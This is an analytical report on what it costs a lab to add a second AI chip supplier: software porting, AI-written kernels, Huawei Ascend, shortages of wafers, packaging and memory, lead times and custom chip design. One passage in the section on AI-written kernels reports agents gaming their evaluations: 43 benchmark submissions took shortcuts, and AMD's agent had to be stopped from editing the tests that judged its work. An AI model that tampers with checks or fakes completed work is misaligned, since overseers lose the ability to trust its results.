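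Even so, AMD's software has clearly improved. SemiAnalysis once thought AMD had no chance of catching up with Nvidia in accelerators. It now thinks AMD has a great chance, provided AMD solves this shortage and its problems manufacturing complete racks. Microsoft gave up on AMD after the MI300X because of poor software and unreliable memory, and skipped two generations, but is coming back for the MI455X.

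There is less independent evidence about Google's and Amazon's software. JAX is the natural choice on a TPU, and labs whose code is in PyTorch have had more difficulty. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta to make PyTorch run better on TPUs. Google had an obvious reason to, since most outside developers use PyTorch. For Trainium, the strongest evidence is Anthropic's success with it, but Anthropic helped write the software, so a newcomer can't judge from that how hard Trainium will be to use.

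### How much of this AI can do

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that its Claude Mythos Preview model had cut the time needed for one port to an AMD chip from up to 12 months to about three days. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Claude wrote almost all the kernels by itself. This seems to be the same work that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, described at AMD's conference in July. According to his account, reported by 李 in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, one engineer left Claude working over a weekend on a single rack lent by AMD. On Monday the engineer found a graph showing that performance had climbed the whole time.

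Claude ported only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads the user's text, and did so for only one model. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) describes the resulting speed only as usable. Generating the answer is separate work that depends more on memory, and training is much harder than either. Anthropic also had reason to exaggerate, since it sells Claude and was about to sell its own shares. But Meta's engineers, who had less reason to, found that agents cut the time needed to optimise kernels by a factor of about ten. The agents succeeded on more than 80% of several dozen production kernels. One of these had been twice as slow on AMD's chip as on Nvidia's, and after the agent's changes it was 15 to 20% faster. The agents followed tuning rules that Meta's experts had already worked out and written down for them.

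Zang and colleagues ran a broader test. They asked AI systems to write Triton kernels for 210 operations, with 30 minutes for each, and counted a kernel as correct only if it passed every test. These are the results for Claude Code with Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, on an Nvidia GPU:

| Existing kernels to match | Number | AI's version correct | Speed of correct ones, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
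| PyTorch's standard operations | 110 | 92% | 86% |
| Specialised kernels in vLLM | 50 | 68% | 102% |
| Nvidia's own tuned library | 50 | 94% | 51% |

The AI's kernels usually gave correct results but ran only half as fast as Nvidia's best. The AI failed most often on vLLM's specialised kernels, which are probably the closest of the three groups to what a large lab writes for itself. Newer models would surely do better, but a lab that needs full speed still needs experts or much longer runs.

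On the five other platforms, the same system got 83 to 96% of the standard operations right. It used 1.3 to 2.1 times as many tokens as on Nvidia's chip, and on one anonymous platform its kernels ran at 18% of the speed of the existing ones. Some other systems did much worse on other chips than on Nvidia's. One solved 87% of the operations on Nvidia's chip but 25% on a chip from the Chinese firm Iluvatar CoreX, where the compiler sometimes hung or crashed.

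Each correct kernel cost roughly $2 to $8. The study used over 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.30 per million tokens, and each correct kernel took about 1.5 to 6 million tokens, depending on the system. This estimate is crude because it applies one average price to models with different prices, but an engineer would cost hundreds of times as much.

Checking whether a kernel is reliable is now a bigger problem than writing one. Zang and colleagues caught 43 submissions that had taken shortcuts, such as calling the existing kernel instead of writing a new one. AMD had to stop its kernel-writing agent from editing the tests used to judge its work. *Kernel Forge* (Brodsky, Kashmira and Mars, 2026) notes that most such tools work on isolated kernels and random data, and that developers then have to put the new code back into the model by hand. A kernel can pass all of those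 tests and still fail at one particular number of requests, as Anthropic's did.

AI coding agents also increase demand for test hardware, because each one needs a chip to run its code on. SemiAnalysis has two or three engineers who now fix bugs in AMD's serving software on the day a new model comes out, which they say would have been impossible a few months earlier. But one engineer can easily run dozens of agents at once, and AMD doesn't have enough GPUs for all of its own agents.

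### Chinese labs and Huawei

Most labs can choose when to port their models to another maker's chips. Chinese labs have had less choice since October 2022, when the US government began restricting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. The main domestic alternative is Huawei's Ascend family of accelerators, which has its own kernel language, communication library and framework.

In 2025 Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion weights, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips, and a larger mixture-of-experts version on about 6,000. Because Huawei designed both the chips and the models, this shows that the chips can train large models but not that a customer could easily do the same. Some other Chinese companies have also trained models on Ascend. Zhipu trained GLM-Image, an image-generation model, entirely on Ascend and released it in January 2026. iFlytek, a company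 best known for speech recognition, also trains its models on Huawei's chips and has said that switching delayed it by about three months.

DeepSeek trained R1, the model that made it famous in January 2025, on Nvidia's chips, and within weeks Huawei was offering the model to its cloud customers on its own Ascend chips. DeepSeek then tried to train R1's successor on Ascend, at the government's urging. According to the *Financial Times* in August 2025, it couldn't complete a successful training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to its offices. The chips were unstable, the connections between them were slow and the software was worse than Nvidia's. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept Ascend for inference, and the successor missed its planned launch in May.

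Like Meta, DeepSeek found inference easier to move than training. It couldn't move its training in the time it had, despite strong engineers, political pressure and Huawei's help. The reports date from 2025 and early 2026, and Huawei's software has presumably improved since.

### An estimate of the fixed cost

Some of the switching cost is the same whether the lab buys a thousand of the new chips or a million. The table gives estimates of this fixed cost for a large lab that moves both training and inference, and for a small one that only serves models using open-source software. The estimates are based on assumed prices of $1 million a year per engineer, as in the earlier estimate, and $3 an hour to rent each test chip.

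| Item | Large lab | Small lab | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porting and tuning | $46 million (46 engineers for a year) | $1.3 million (2.5 engineers for six months) | Number of Meta authors on its AMD paper; size of SemiAnalysis' team. The durations are assumptions |
| Checking results | $10 million (10 engineers for a year) | $0.5 million (1 engineer for six months) | Assumption |
| Test chips | $53 million (2,000 for a year) | $0.8 million (64 for six months) | Size of Meta's language-model cluster on AMD; the small lab's number and both durations are assumptions |
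| Total to switch | $109 million | $2.6 million | |
| Upkeep each year after that | $28 million (15 engineers, 500 chips) | $1.4 million (1 engineer, 16 chips) | Assumption |

These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Some people on Meta's author list surely spent only part of a year on the work, and others who helped may not be on the list. Meta's team already used AI agents, so the estimate includes the agents' help. Tokens add little to the cost of writing kernels, since a thousand kernels at $8 each would cost $8,000, but agents working on a whole training system would use far more tokens. Test chips make up nearly half of the large lab's bill, and AI is unlikely to reduce that cost.

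If the new chips do the same work for 20% less, counting power and hosting, the large lab recovers its $109 million after moving about $545 million of computing, which is about 6% of what Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026. The small lab needs to move $13 million. If it also trains its own models, it might need ten engineers and 256 test chips for a year, which would cost about $17 million, and it would have to move about $84 million of computing to recover that. A lab that spends $100 million a year on computing would have to move almost all of it to break even in the first year.

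The estimate leaves out the cost of delay. If switching holds up a new model by three months, as it did at iFlytek, the lost sales could exceed everything in the table.

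## The manufacturing capacity a second supplier needs

A lab that has ported its models to AMD's GPUs and checked the results still needs AMD to deliver enough GPUs. AMD can't simply raise production when a big order arrives. Like Nvidia, Google and Amazon, it buys wafers, packaging and memory from a few manufacturers that have more orders than they can fill.

Nvidia is short of supply too. In NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, the company said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of about 100% in its next fiscal year, but it expected only about 70% because it couldn't get enough parts. It expected supply to keep limiting its growth until at least January 2028. By November it had raised its growth forecast to about 75%, according to Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. So a lab that turns to AMD because Nvidia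 has sold out may find that AMD is waiting for capacity at the same factories.

### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC names its manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more circuits into the same area. AMD's MI355X uses the 3-nanometre process for its computing dies, and the new MI455X uses the 2-nanometre process. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic chips, with Samsung and Intel far behind.

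Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was short of both 3- and 2-nanometre capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and Apple took most of that capacity, so accelerators also compete with phones for wafers. But Amazon's chip-design unit, Annapurna, obtained more 3-nanometre capacity after it sent more AI chip designs to be manufactured, so TSMC does make room for Nvidia's rivals, at least for one as large as Amazon.

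A new leading-edge factory takes two to three years to build, and its output then rises gradually. TSMC can gain some capacity sooner by converting older lines. Even then, a wafer spends about three months in the factory before its dies are ready for packaging.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC does close to 90% of the packaging that current accelerators need, and the industry measures capacity in wafers' worth of interposers. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) puts TSMC's CoWoS capacity at an estimated 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and its plan for 2028 at 260,000. Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) cites market talk that it may reach at least 200,000 in 2027.

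Packaging lines are quicker to add than wafer factories, but in July equipment makers were still quoting delivery times of at least seven to nine months, and TSMC hadn't yet decided how to split its orders among them. A machine that TSMC orders in December 2026 would therefore arrive between July and September 2027 at the earliest, and TSMC would still have to install and test it.

Some of the packaging demand that TSMC can't meet goes to other companies. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" at the company's July earnings conference, and that outside packaging firms were expanding. Wei was responding to a question about Intel's rival process, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. AsiaAI.FYI names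 the packaging firm Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC as other outlets, but Nvidia is buying capacity there too, so that capacity isn't reserved for its competitors.

TSMC has reportedly considered raising its CoWoS prices by 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). That would probably matter much less to a lab than the shortage does. Akimitsu argues that when an input is a small part of a product's cost, making it more expensive barely changes that cost, and the real danger is losing the input altogether. This seems right for packaging but is much less convincing for memory.

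### High-bandwidth memory

Akimitsu gives the HBM market a score of 4,174 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares in percent. One firm with the whole market would score 10,000, and three equal firms would score 3,333. Shares of 57% for SK Hynix, 22% for Samsung and 21% for Micron, roughly their shares in late 2025, give a score of 4,174.

Memory makers sell much of their output well ahead. SK Hynix said in October 2025 that customers had already reserved everything it would make in 2026. Expansion is slow because a new memory factory takes about as long to build as a logic factory. Makers can also switch existing lines from ordinary memory to HBM, which uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte. Each switch therefore reduces the supply of memory for phones, PCs and servers and raises its price.

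Nvidia said in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would go higher in 2027. It forecast that its gross margin would fall from 75% to 71–72% by the end of its fiscal year, then recover slightly when it raised its own prices.

The same increase would hurt a cheaper rival more. Memory makes up two-thirds of the big American chip designers' component spending. If it made up the same share of all production costs, Nvidia would spend about $17 on memory for every $100 of sales, and a rival with a 55% margin would spend $30. A 20% rise in memory prices would then reduce Nvidia's margin by a little over 3 points and the rival's by 6. Two-thirds is too high for complete racks, which contain many other parts, but the comparison holds as long as both companies' products use similar amounts of memory.

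### Substrates

The packaged dies and memory sit on a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects them to the rest of the server. More companies make substrates than make HBM, with Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan among the main ones, but the materials come from fewer firms. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes nearly all the insulating film in high-end substrates. Nittobo, also Japanese, is the dominant maker of the special glass cloth that keeps large substrates from warping.

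The same companies make substrates for PC and server processors, so it's hard to say how much capacity is available for accelerators. Larger packages need larger substrates with more layers, which take more factory time and are more likely to have defects. Substrates get less attention than packaging or memory, but a designer that reserves only the other parts can't ship its accelerators.

### How designers reserve capacity

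A designer usually gives its manufacturers a forecast first and firm orders later. Manufacturers use the forecast for planning but can't rely on it. When capacity is short, they want more than a forecast, because they could spend billions on a factory and then see demand fall. A designer can take on some of that risk with a prepayment, which the manufacturer later deducts from its bills, or with a take-or-pay commitment over several years.

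The need for long-term commitments favours the company with the most cash and the surest customers. Suppose a packaging line costs $1 billion and pays for itself in three years. If a chip designer orders for only one year, the manufacturer has to find other customers for the remaining two. A three-year commitment removes most of that risk. AMD can make such commitments too, but its data-centre business is less than a tenth the size of Nvidia's, so it can't safely promise nearly as much. A long-term order from a lab helps because AMD can use it to back its own commitment to the manufacturer.

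### What Nvidia's $390 billion buys

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's regulatory filing. The commitments cover supply and manufacturing capacity for Nvidia's products, including Vera Rubin. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in August that the largest part fell in the first three years, and in November that the agreements extended through the end of the decade.

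These supply commitments are separate from Nvidia's promises to customers, such as guarantees for neoclouds. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts commitments to suppliers and customers together at $540 billion, about $150 billion more than the supply figure.

To judge whether $390 billion is excessive, compare it with what Nvidia will need to spend:

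1. Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year ending in January 2027 should be about $425 billion, if it meets its $130 billion forecast for the last quarter.
2. Growth of 75% would bring the following year's revenue to about $745 billion.
3. At a gross margin of 72% to 73%, production would cost about $205 billion in that year.
4. The commitments would therefore cover a little under two years of production at that rate.

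That isn't much for a company with agreements that run to 2030 and more demand than it can meet. If Nvidia were buying up capacity to keep it from rivals, it would probably have parts to spare, and it says it has none.

The speed of the increase is harder to explain by demand alone. Commitments rose 40% in a quarter when revenue rose 20%. Over the same months, Nvidia raised its growth forecast by only five percentage points, or about $21 billion of revenue that would cost about $6 billion to produce. Most of the $111 billion increase must therefore cover something else. Some of it probably turned orders Nvidia already expected to place into firm ones, and some pays for supply in later years. Higher memory prices also raise the total without adding any chips.

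The accusation in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is partly justified for 2027 deliveries, because supply for that year is largely fixed and AMD can't use a packaging slot that Nvidia has reserved. A rival that signs later has to wait for new lines. For 2029, the same commitments may instead expand supply, since they give TSMC and the memory makers a reason to build. Whether rivals benefit then depends on how much of the new capacity Nvidia has already claimed, which neither Nvidia nor its suppliers disclose.

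The available evidence suggests that rivals are still growing. Amazon obtained more 3-nanometre wafers, and Broadcom's TPU shipments are still rising fast. The exclusion of rivals would be a much bigger worry if Amazon and Broadcom had stalled while Nvidia's commitments rose.

### Allocations among designers

TSMC doesn't publish how many wafers each customer gets, so the figures are analysts' estimates. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley expected chip designers to use about a million CoWoS wafers in 2026. It forecast 595,000 for Nvidia (about 60%), 150,000 for Broadcom (about 15%) and 105,000 for AMD (about 11%). Most of Broadcom's were for Google's TPUs.

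That forecast is old, and Google has probably done better than it implied. Assuming 12 to 16 TPUs fit on a wafer, the 800,000 that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 used 50,000 to 67,000 wafers. At that pace, a full year would take 200,000 to 270,000 wafers.

*TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley now expects AMD's use of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. This is good news for a lab that wants a second source, but perhaps less so than it seems. The bank attributes the rise to demand for processors to run AI agents, which probably include AMD's server processors as well as its GPUs. TSMC is also adding capacity so fast that Nvidia's share can fall even as it gets more wafers.

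### What one gigawatt takes

The share of the world's manufacturing output that a lab would need for one gigawatt of AMD's MI355X GPUs depends on how much power each one requires. The GPU itself draws up to 1,400 watts, and the assumed total is about 2,500 watts once processors, networking, cooling and other equipment are included. This is similar to Nvidia's ratio. Nvidia expects a 4.25-gigawatt site in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million GPUs, or about 2,800 watts of site power for each of its newer chips, which draw more power than the MI355X.

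The steps are:

1. One gigawatt divided by 2,500 watts gives 400,000 working accelerators.
2. Packaging ruins a few of them. TSMC's CoWoS yield, the share of packages that work, is above 98%, according to the title of Chen (2026), *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*. At 98%, AMD has to start about 408,000.
3. Each MI355X has eight HBM stacks of 36 gigabytes, so the order needs about 3.3 million stacks, or 118 million gigabytes.
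4. Each also has eight computing dies of about 110 square millimetres. Roughly 580 fit on a wafer and perhaps 520 of them work, so 3.3 million dies need about 6,300 wafers.
5. The interposer covers roughly 2,800 square millimetres. A wafer has 25 times that area, but rectangles fit badly on a disc and only about 12 come out whole. That makes 34,000 packaging wafers.

TSMC's 130,000 packaging wafers a month come to 1.56 million a year. If that is 90% of world output, the world total is about 1.73 million a year. The table uses an assumed world output of 150,000 3-nanometre wafers a month.

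The estimate for world HBM output is rougher. The industry shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. A Blackwell chip has 288 gigabytes of HBM and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which is about 115 gigabytes for each. At that ratio, the quarter's chips used about 520 million gigabytes. If output has since doubled, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue has in a year, the current rate is about 4.2 billion gigabytes a year.

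| Input | One gigawatt | Yearly world output | Share for 1 GW | Share for 6 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | 6,300 | 1.8 million (assumed) | 0.35% | 2% |
| Packaging wafers | 34,000 | 1.73 million | 2% | 12% |
| HBM | 118 million GB | 4.2 billion GB (estimated) | 2.8% | 17% |

Wafers for the computing dies are the easiest part to secure, because each supplies 65 accelerators, while a packaging wafer supplies 12. They may be harder to get for the MI455X, which needs TSMC's newest process just as other companies move to it. The estimate leaves out the MI355X's two other dies, which TSMC makes on an older process.

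A separate check gives a higher figure. Nvidia says it can earn about $25 billion from each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin. Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the October quarter, so Nvidia shipped roughly half a gigawatt of it and 3.5 gigawatts of everything else, or 16 gigawatts a year at that rate. If Nvidia ships two-thirds of the world's total, that total is 24 gigawatts a year, and one gigawatt is about 4% of it.

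The two methods give different results partly because 130,000 wafers a month is the capacity at the end of the year, while the chips sold in October were packaged months earlier, when capacity was lower. Designers also use CoWoS for some chips that aren't accelerators. The share for one gigawatt is probably about 2% to 4%.

One gigawatt is a big order for AMD, though. It would take 34,000 packaging wafers, about a third of the 105,000 that Morgan Stanley expected AMD to get in 2026, and AMD needs some of that year's supply for other products.

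### Six gigawatts for OpenAI

Six gigawatts of MI355X would need 2.4 million working GPUs, nearly 20 million HBM stacks and 204,000 packaging wafers. That many wafers is about twice AMD's expected allocation for 2026. Six gigawatts would also be a quarter of the world's annual accelerator output, according to the estimate based on Nvidia's revenue.

OpenAI's deal, however, starts with AMD's MI450 series. The MI455X in that series has 432 gigabytes of HBM, 50% more than the MI355X. If AMD's racks match Nvidia's ratio of about 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, six gigawatts would need about 930 million gigabytes of HBM, or 22% of current yearly output. The MI455X's package is also larger. If only eight fit on a wafer, the order would need about 270,000 packaging wafers, or 16% of current yearly output.

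OpenAI will take the chips in stages. Deliveries spread over four years would need about 4% of today's packaging output each year and between 5% and 6% of today's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) output. Those shares would fall by about half if the manufacturers doubled their output. TSMC plans to double its output of CoWoS, its advanced packaging, by 2028.

Meta has also committed to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and Anthropic to 2, which brings the total with OpenAI's order to 14. Based on the MI455X estimates, the three orders would need about 630,000 packaging wafers, six times AMD's expected allocation for 2026. They'd also need about 2.2 billion gigabytes of HBM, more than half of what the world now makes in a year. AMD can probably deliver this over several years if its allocation keeps growing, but not by 2028 without a much larger share of both packaging and HBM.

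### When an order adds capacity

If a lab orders one gigawatt of AMD's GPUs for delivery in six months, new packaging lines can't be ready in time because the equipment takes longer than that to arrive. AMD has to use packaging capacity it has already reserved or get slots from TSMC that another designer wanted, so some other buyer gets fewer chips.

Such a move can even reduce the world's computing power. The MI355X carries as much HBM as Nvidia's B300. If memory is the tightest input and a lab's software runs 20% slower on AMD's chip, every stack that moves from Nvidia to AMD does 20% less work for that lab. The lab may still be right to buy AMD's chips, because it would otherwise have waited, but the purchase doesn't ease the shortage.

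An order for 2029 gives TSMC time to install packaging lines and memory makers time to finish factories. Whether they do depends on who pays if demand collapses. If the lab makes a firm commitment to buy, AMD can make one to its manufacturers, and they can add capacity to meet it. An announcement of several gigawatts without that commitment adds little to the forecasts they already have. Nvidia's customers wanted about 100% growth when the factories could support 70%, so demand alone doesn't produce chips in time.

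Even a firm order adds no capacity if the lab would otherwise have placed it with Nvidia. TSMC's plan to double its packaging capacity by 2028 already reflects what its customers expect to sell, so moving a gigawatt of orders from Nvidia to AMD doesn't change the number of packages TSMC has to make. The order adds capacity if it comes on top of that demand or pays for production that wouldn't otherwise exist, such as a new Amkor line for a chip that doesn't need TSMC's packaging. The lab also has to cover every input in short supply. A new line that could package another gigawatt of MI355X chips can't do so until someone makes 3.3 million more stacks of memory.

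By this measure, most of the chips AMD delivers to OpenAI in 2027 will be made with capacity that other chip designers would have used. The later gigawatts could come mostly from new capacity if AMD and its manufacturers make firm commitments about two or three years before the chips are due.

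## How long it takes to bring a second chip into use

Manufacturers need firm orders two or three years ahead to build new capacity, but a lab looking for a second source usually wants chips sooner. The time from decision to usable equipment depends on how the lab gets the chips. Renting a rival supplier's chips from a cloud takes a few weeks for a test and about a year for a large amount. Ordering chips from AMD or another seller takes 12 to 18 months in the current shortage. Designing its own chip takes a lab two to four years.

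### Renting a rival's chips

A lab that needs only enough chips to test its software can start renting almost at once. In May 2026, Google was charging $2.70 an hour for each sixth-generation TPU, with no long commitment, according to Tom's Hardware. A thousand of them would cost about $2 million a month. Labs can also increasingly rent Google's TPUs through other clouds, including Oracle's. Two smaller clouds, Vultr and TensorWave, run data centres with AMD's GPUs. The main fixed cost is porting, estimated earlier at roughly $109 million for a large lab and $2.6 million for a small one.

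Large orders of chips take longer because the cloud provider has to install them. Anthropic signed its expanded deal with Amazon on 20 April 2026 and expected nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity by the end of the year, about eight months later. The TPUs it had contracted for two weeks before that deal start arriving in 2027.

Eight months is probably too optimistic for a new customer. Anthropic first committed to Amazon's chips in September 2023, and Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips built for Anthropic, in October 2025. By the time of the 2026 deal, engineers had already done most of the porting and Amazon was building capacity. A lab without that history should expect closer to 12 to 18 months, which is how far ahead Anthropic normally procures capacity.

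A lab that rents capacity still has to make a long commitment. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years in return for capacity, 钛媒体 reports.

### Ordering chips from AMD

AMD doesn't publish lead times, so the best guide is its large customers' experience. OpenAI signed its 6-gigawatt deal with AMD in October 2025, before the chip it wanted was in production. In July 2026 AMD said that Helios, its first complete rack of accelerators, was in full production (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). By early November OpenAI had its first Helios racks running, about 13 months after signing.

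Anthropic got its first racks much faster. It announced its AMD deal on 22 July 2026, with the main deliveries due to begin in the first half of 2027. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) lists Anthropic among the five customers that had Helios racks online by 3 November. A few racks can arrive within four months if the chip is already shipping and AMD wants the customer badly enough. AMD did want Anthropic, since it also agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company.

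Companies too small to deal with AMD directly wait longer, because they buy from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, which were due to begin shipping AMD's Helios racks only in the last quarter of 2026. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE as due to ship them.

A lab that orders in January 2027 will also find that AMD has promised much of that year's output. AMD's customers plan to install roughly 3 gigawatts in 2027, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts on an earnings call that the company knew which data centres the GPUs were going to. Demand exceeds supply, according to 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), an account of the same call. AMD found more supply during the autumn and raised its forecast for 2027, so a late buyer might get some chips that year but could not count on a large number.

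Nvidia's customers wait about as long. *AI Hardware Survey* (Blake, 2026) reports lead times of 12 to 18 months for companies that placed volume orders for the B200 in May 2026, and reseller quotes of 36 to 52 weeks for servers with the much older H100. These figures come from a small trade site and apply to ordinary companies, not the largest labs. But they match Anthropic's planning horizon and suggest that a lab wouldn't lose much time by ordering from AMD instead.

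A lab that buys its test machines has a higher fixed cost than one that rents them. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse*, puts the price of a Helios rack with 72 MI455X chips at $5 million to $5.5 million. The earlier porting estimate assumed a cluster of about 2,000 chips, which would take 28 racks and cost $140 million to $154 million to buy, compared with $53 million to rent for a year. The buyer can use the racks to serve users afterwards, but a lab that isn't sure about AMD should rent first.

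By the time a large order of AMD's current chips arrives, the next generation, the MI500, may be the better buy. AMD is already working with several labs to suit the MI500 to their plans, and OpenAI says it will use the chip. A lab ordering now can test only the current chip, and has to decide whether to tune its kernels for that one or wait for the MI500.

### Designing a chip

A custom chip goes through five stages, and the lab writes software during most of them. The durations below are estimates for a lab designing its first accelerator.

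| Stage | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and choice of design partner | 6–12 | Assumption |
| Design | 9–18 | OpenAI's nine months; the upper figure is an assumption |
| First silicon | 3–6 | Reuters' estimate, from 2025 |
| Testing and fixes | 3–6 | Assumption, with no second attempt |
| Start of volume production | 3–6 | About three months in the wafer factory, then packaging and assembly |
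| Total | 24–48 | |

**Specification** means deciding what the chip is for. The lab chooses how much memory it needs, how fast the connections should be and which kinds of arithmetic to support, based on a guess about what its models will look like in two or three years. This can go wrong. Microsoft reportedly designed its first accelerator, Maia 100, more for image processing than for generative AI, and the chip never ran Microsoft's AI services at scale.

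**Design** turns the specification into a description of every circuit. Engineers simulate the chip to find mistakes, and a partner such as Broadcom works out where to place the circuits on the silicon. The stage ends with tape-out, when the company sends the finished layout to the foundry. Late changes can delay the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's Maia 200 came out about six months late after changes requested by OpenAI made the simulations unstable and some of the chip team left.

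**First silicon** is the first batch of real chips. To produce it, the foundry makes a new set of masks and then processes the wafers. Reuters reported in March 2025 that this typically costs tens of millions of dollars and takes three to six months, with no guarantee that the chip will work.

Engineers first test whether the chip switches on, and eventually whether it runs the lab's models correctly at the intended speed and power. They can work around some faults in software. For the rest, the company has to correct the layout and pay for new masks, which adds three to six months.

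**Volume production** needs wafers, packaging and memory that the company must reserve long before it knows whether the chip works. It also needs circuit boards, racks and a network. A lab that designs its own chip still has to buy from several other companies. For OpenAI's chip, the contract manufacturer Celestica handles the boards and racks, and Broadcom supplies the networking chips. OpenAI chose AMD's server processors to use alongside its first accelerators.

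Engineers can start writing the software before the chip exists by running early kernels on a simulator. But the lab has to write all of it itself, whereas AMD's customers share the work with AMD and with one another.

### How long OpenAI's chip really took

OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership on 13 October 2025 and showed the first chip, Jalapeño, on 24 June 2026. If a lab counts from the announcement, a custom accelerator could appear to take about eight months.

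Development took much longer. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI and Broadcom started working together in April 2024 or earlier, more than 18 months before they announced the deal. In February 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI had about 40 people working on a chip with Broadcom and expected to finish the design within a few months.

OpenAI (2026) gives a shorter figure of nine months, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. The summary of its announcement describes this as the time from design to production, but in the main text the nine months end at tape-out. By the day of the announcement, samples were running one of OpenAI's models in the lab at the planned speed and power. TSMC needs about three months to process a wafer, and packaging comes after that, so tape-out can hardly have been later than March 2026. The nine months must therefore have begun by June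 2025, at least four months before the partnership became public. Reuters had described a nearly finished design in February 2025, so OpenAI either started again or left some earlier work out of its count.

OpenAI plans to install the first Jalapeño systems by the end of 2026, which would be at least 32 months after it started work with Broadcom. That is still quick, and OpenAI says its own models sped up parts of the design. It also had a large team, an experienced partner and a narrow goal, since Jalapeño only runs inference. OpenAI says early tests show much better performance per watt than the best current chips, but it has promised detailed results only for later. Installing the full 10 gigawatts should take until the end of 2029.

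### Custom chips that came late or never

Some projects fail even after producing a working chip. Tesla spent years on Dojo, a system for training its driving software, and produced a chip with 50 billion transistors. In August 2025 it disbanded the team. Elon Musk said Tesla's plans had converged on a later chip, AI6. About 20 of the engineers left to found a company. Tesla now trains on Nvidia's hardware.

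Meta dropped an early inference chip after a small trial and bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022, Reuters reported. A buyer whose own chip fails has to go back to the supplier it was trying to avoid and wait behind other customers.

Selling to outsiders doesn't remove the risk. Intel designed its Gaudi 3 accelerator to sell to other companies, but the chip's software was immature, and in 2024 Intel cut its shipment target by more than 30%.

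These cases don't give a failure rate, because journalists write more about cancelled chips than about successful ones, but they suggest that the first chip is the hardest. Google has been through seven generations of TPU with Broadcom. Meta recovered from its failed chip, put MTIA into large-scale use, and in March 2026 announced four more generations through 2027, or about one every six months. Microsoft's Maia 200 was late, but it went into service in January 2026 and has run OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A lab that designs its own accelerator should probably budget for two chips and treat the first as practice.

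### What the design costs

Published estimates of the cost of designing an advanced chip range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $1 billion, and they don't all cover the same things. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom*, says that taking a complex processor from idea to production can cost hundreds of millions, but doesn't break the sum down. Reuters' sources said in February 2025 that one version of a chip for a large programme could cost $500 million, and that the software and surrounding hardware could double that. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated about $540 million for a chip on TSMC's 5-nanometre process, including software, checking the design and making prototypes; newer processes cost more.

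These figures exclude the chips a lab would use and the cost of failure, and a second attempt could add hundreds of millions. OpenAI hasn't said what Jalapeño cost.

Suppose a chip's design and software cost $1 billion, and the finished chip does the same work for 20% less than Nvidia's. The lab would recover that money after moving $5 billion of computing to the new chip. Anthropic could do that within a year at its 2026 rate of spending. A lab that spends $100 million a year would need 50 years, and the chip would be obsolete long before then. A lab that brings out a new chip every year has to recover the design cost every year.

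### Why a building suits one maker's racks

A lab may have a second supplier's chips but no data centre that can house them. Data centres used to hold fairly similar air-cooled racks, so an owner could replace one maker's servers with another's. Accelerator racks now need so much power and cooling that engineers design the building around a particular rack model.

AMD's Helios and Nvidia's current rack, Oberon, both hold 72 accelerators, but Helios is about twice as wide. The Stack reported that Helios follows Open Rack Wide, a design Meta proposed in autumn 2025 as a common industry standard, along with shared rules for power and cooling. A row with space for 20 Oberon racks fits about 10 Helios racks, and therefore half as many chips. The newer chips draw more power, so the row might run out of electricity before it runs out of space, but its layout would still be wrong. The pipes have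 to deliver enough liquid to each rack at the right temperature, the floor has to carry the rack's weight, and the cables between racks can't be longer than the network allows.

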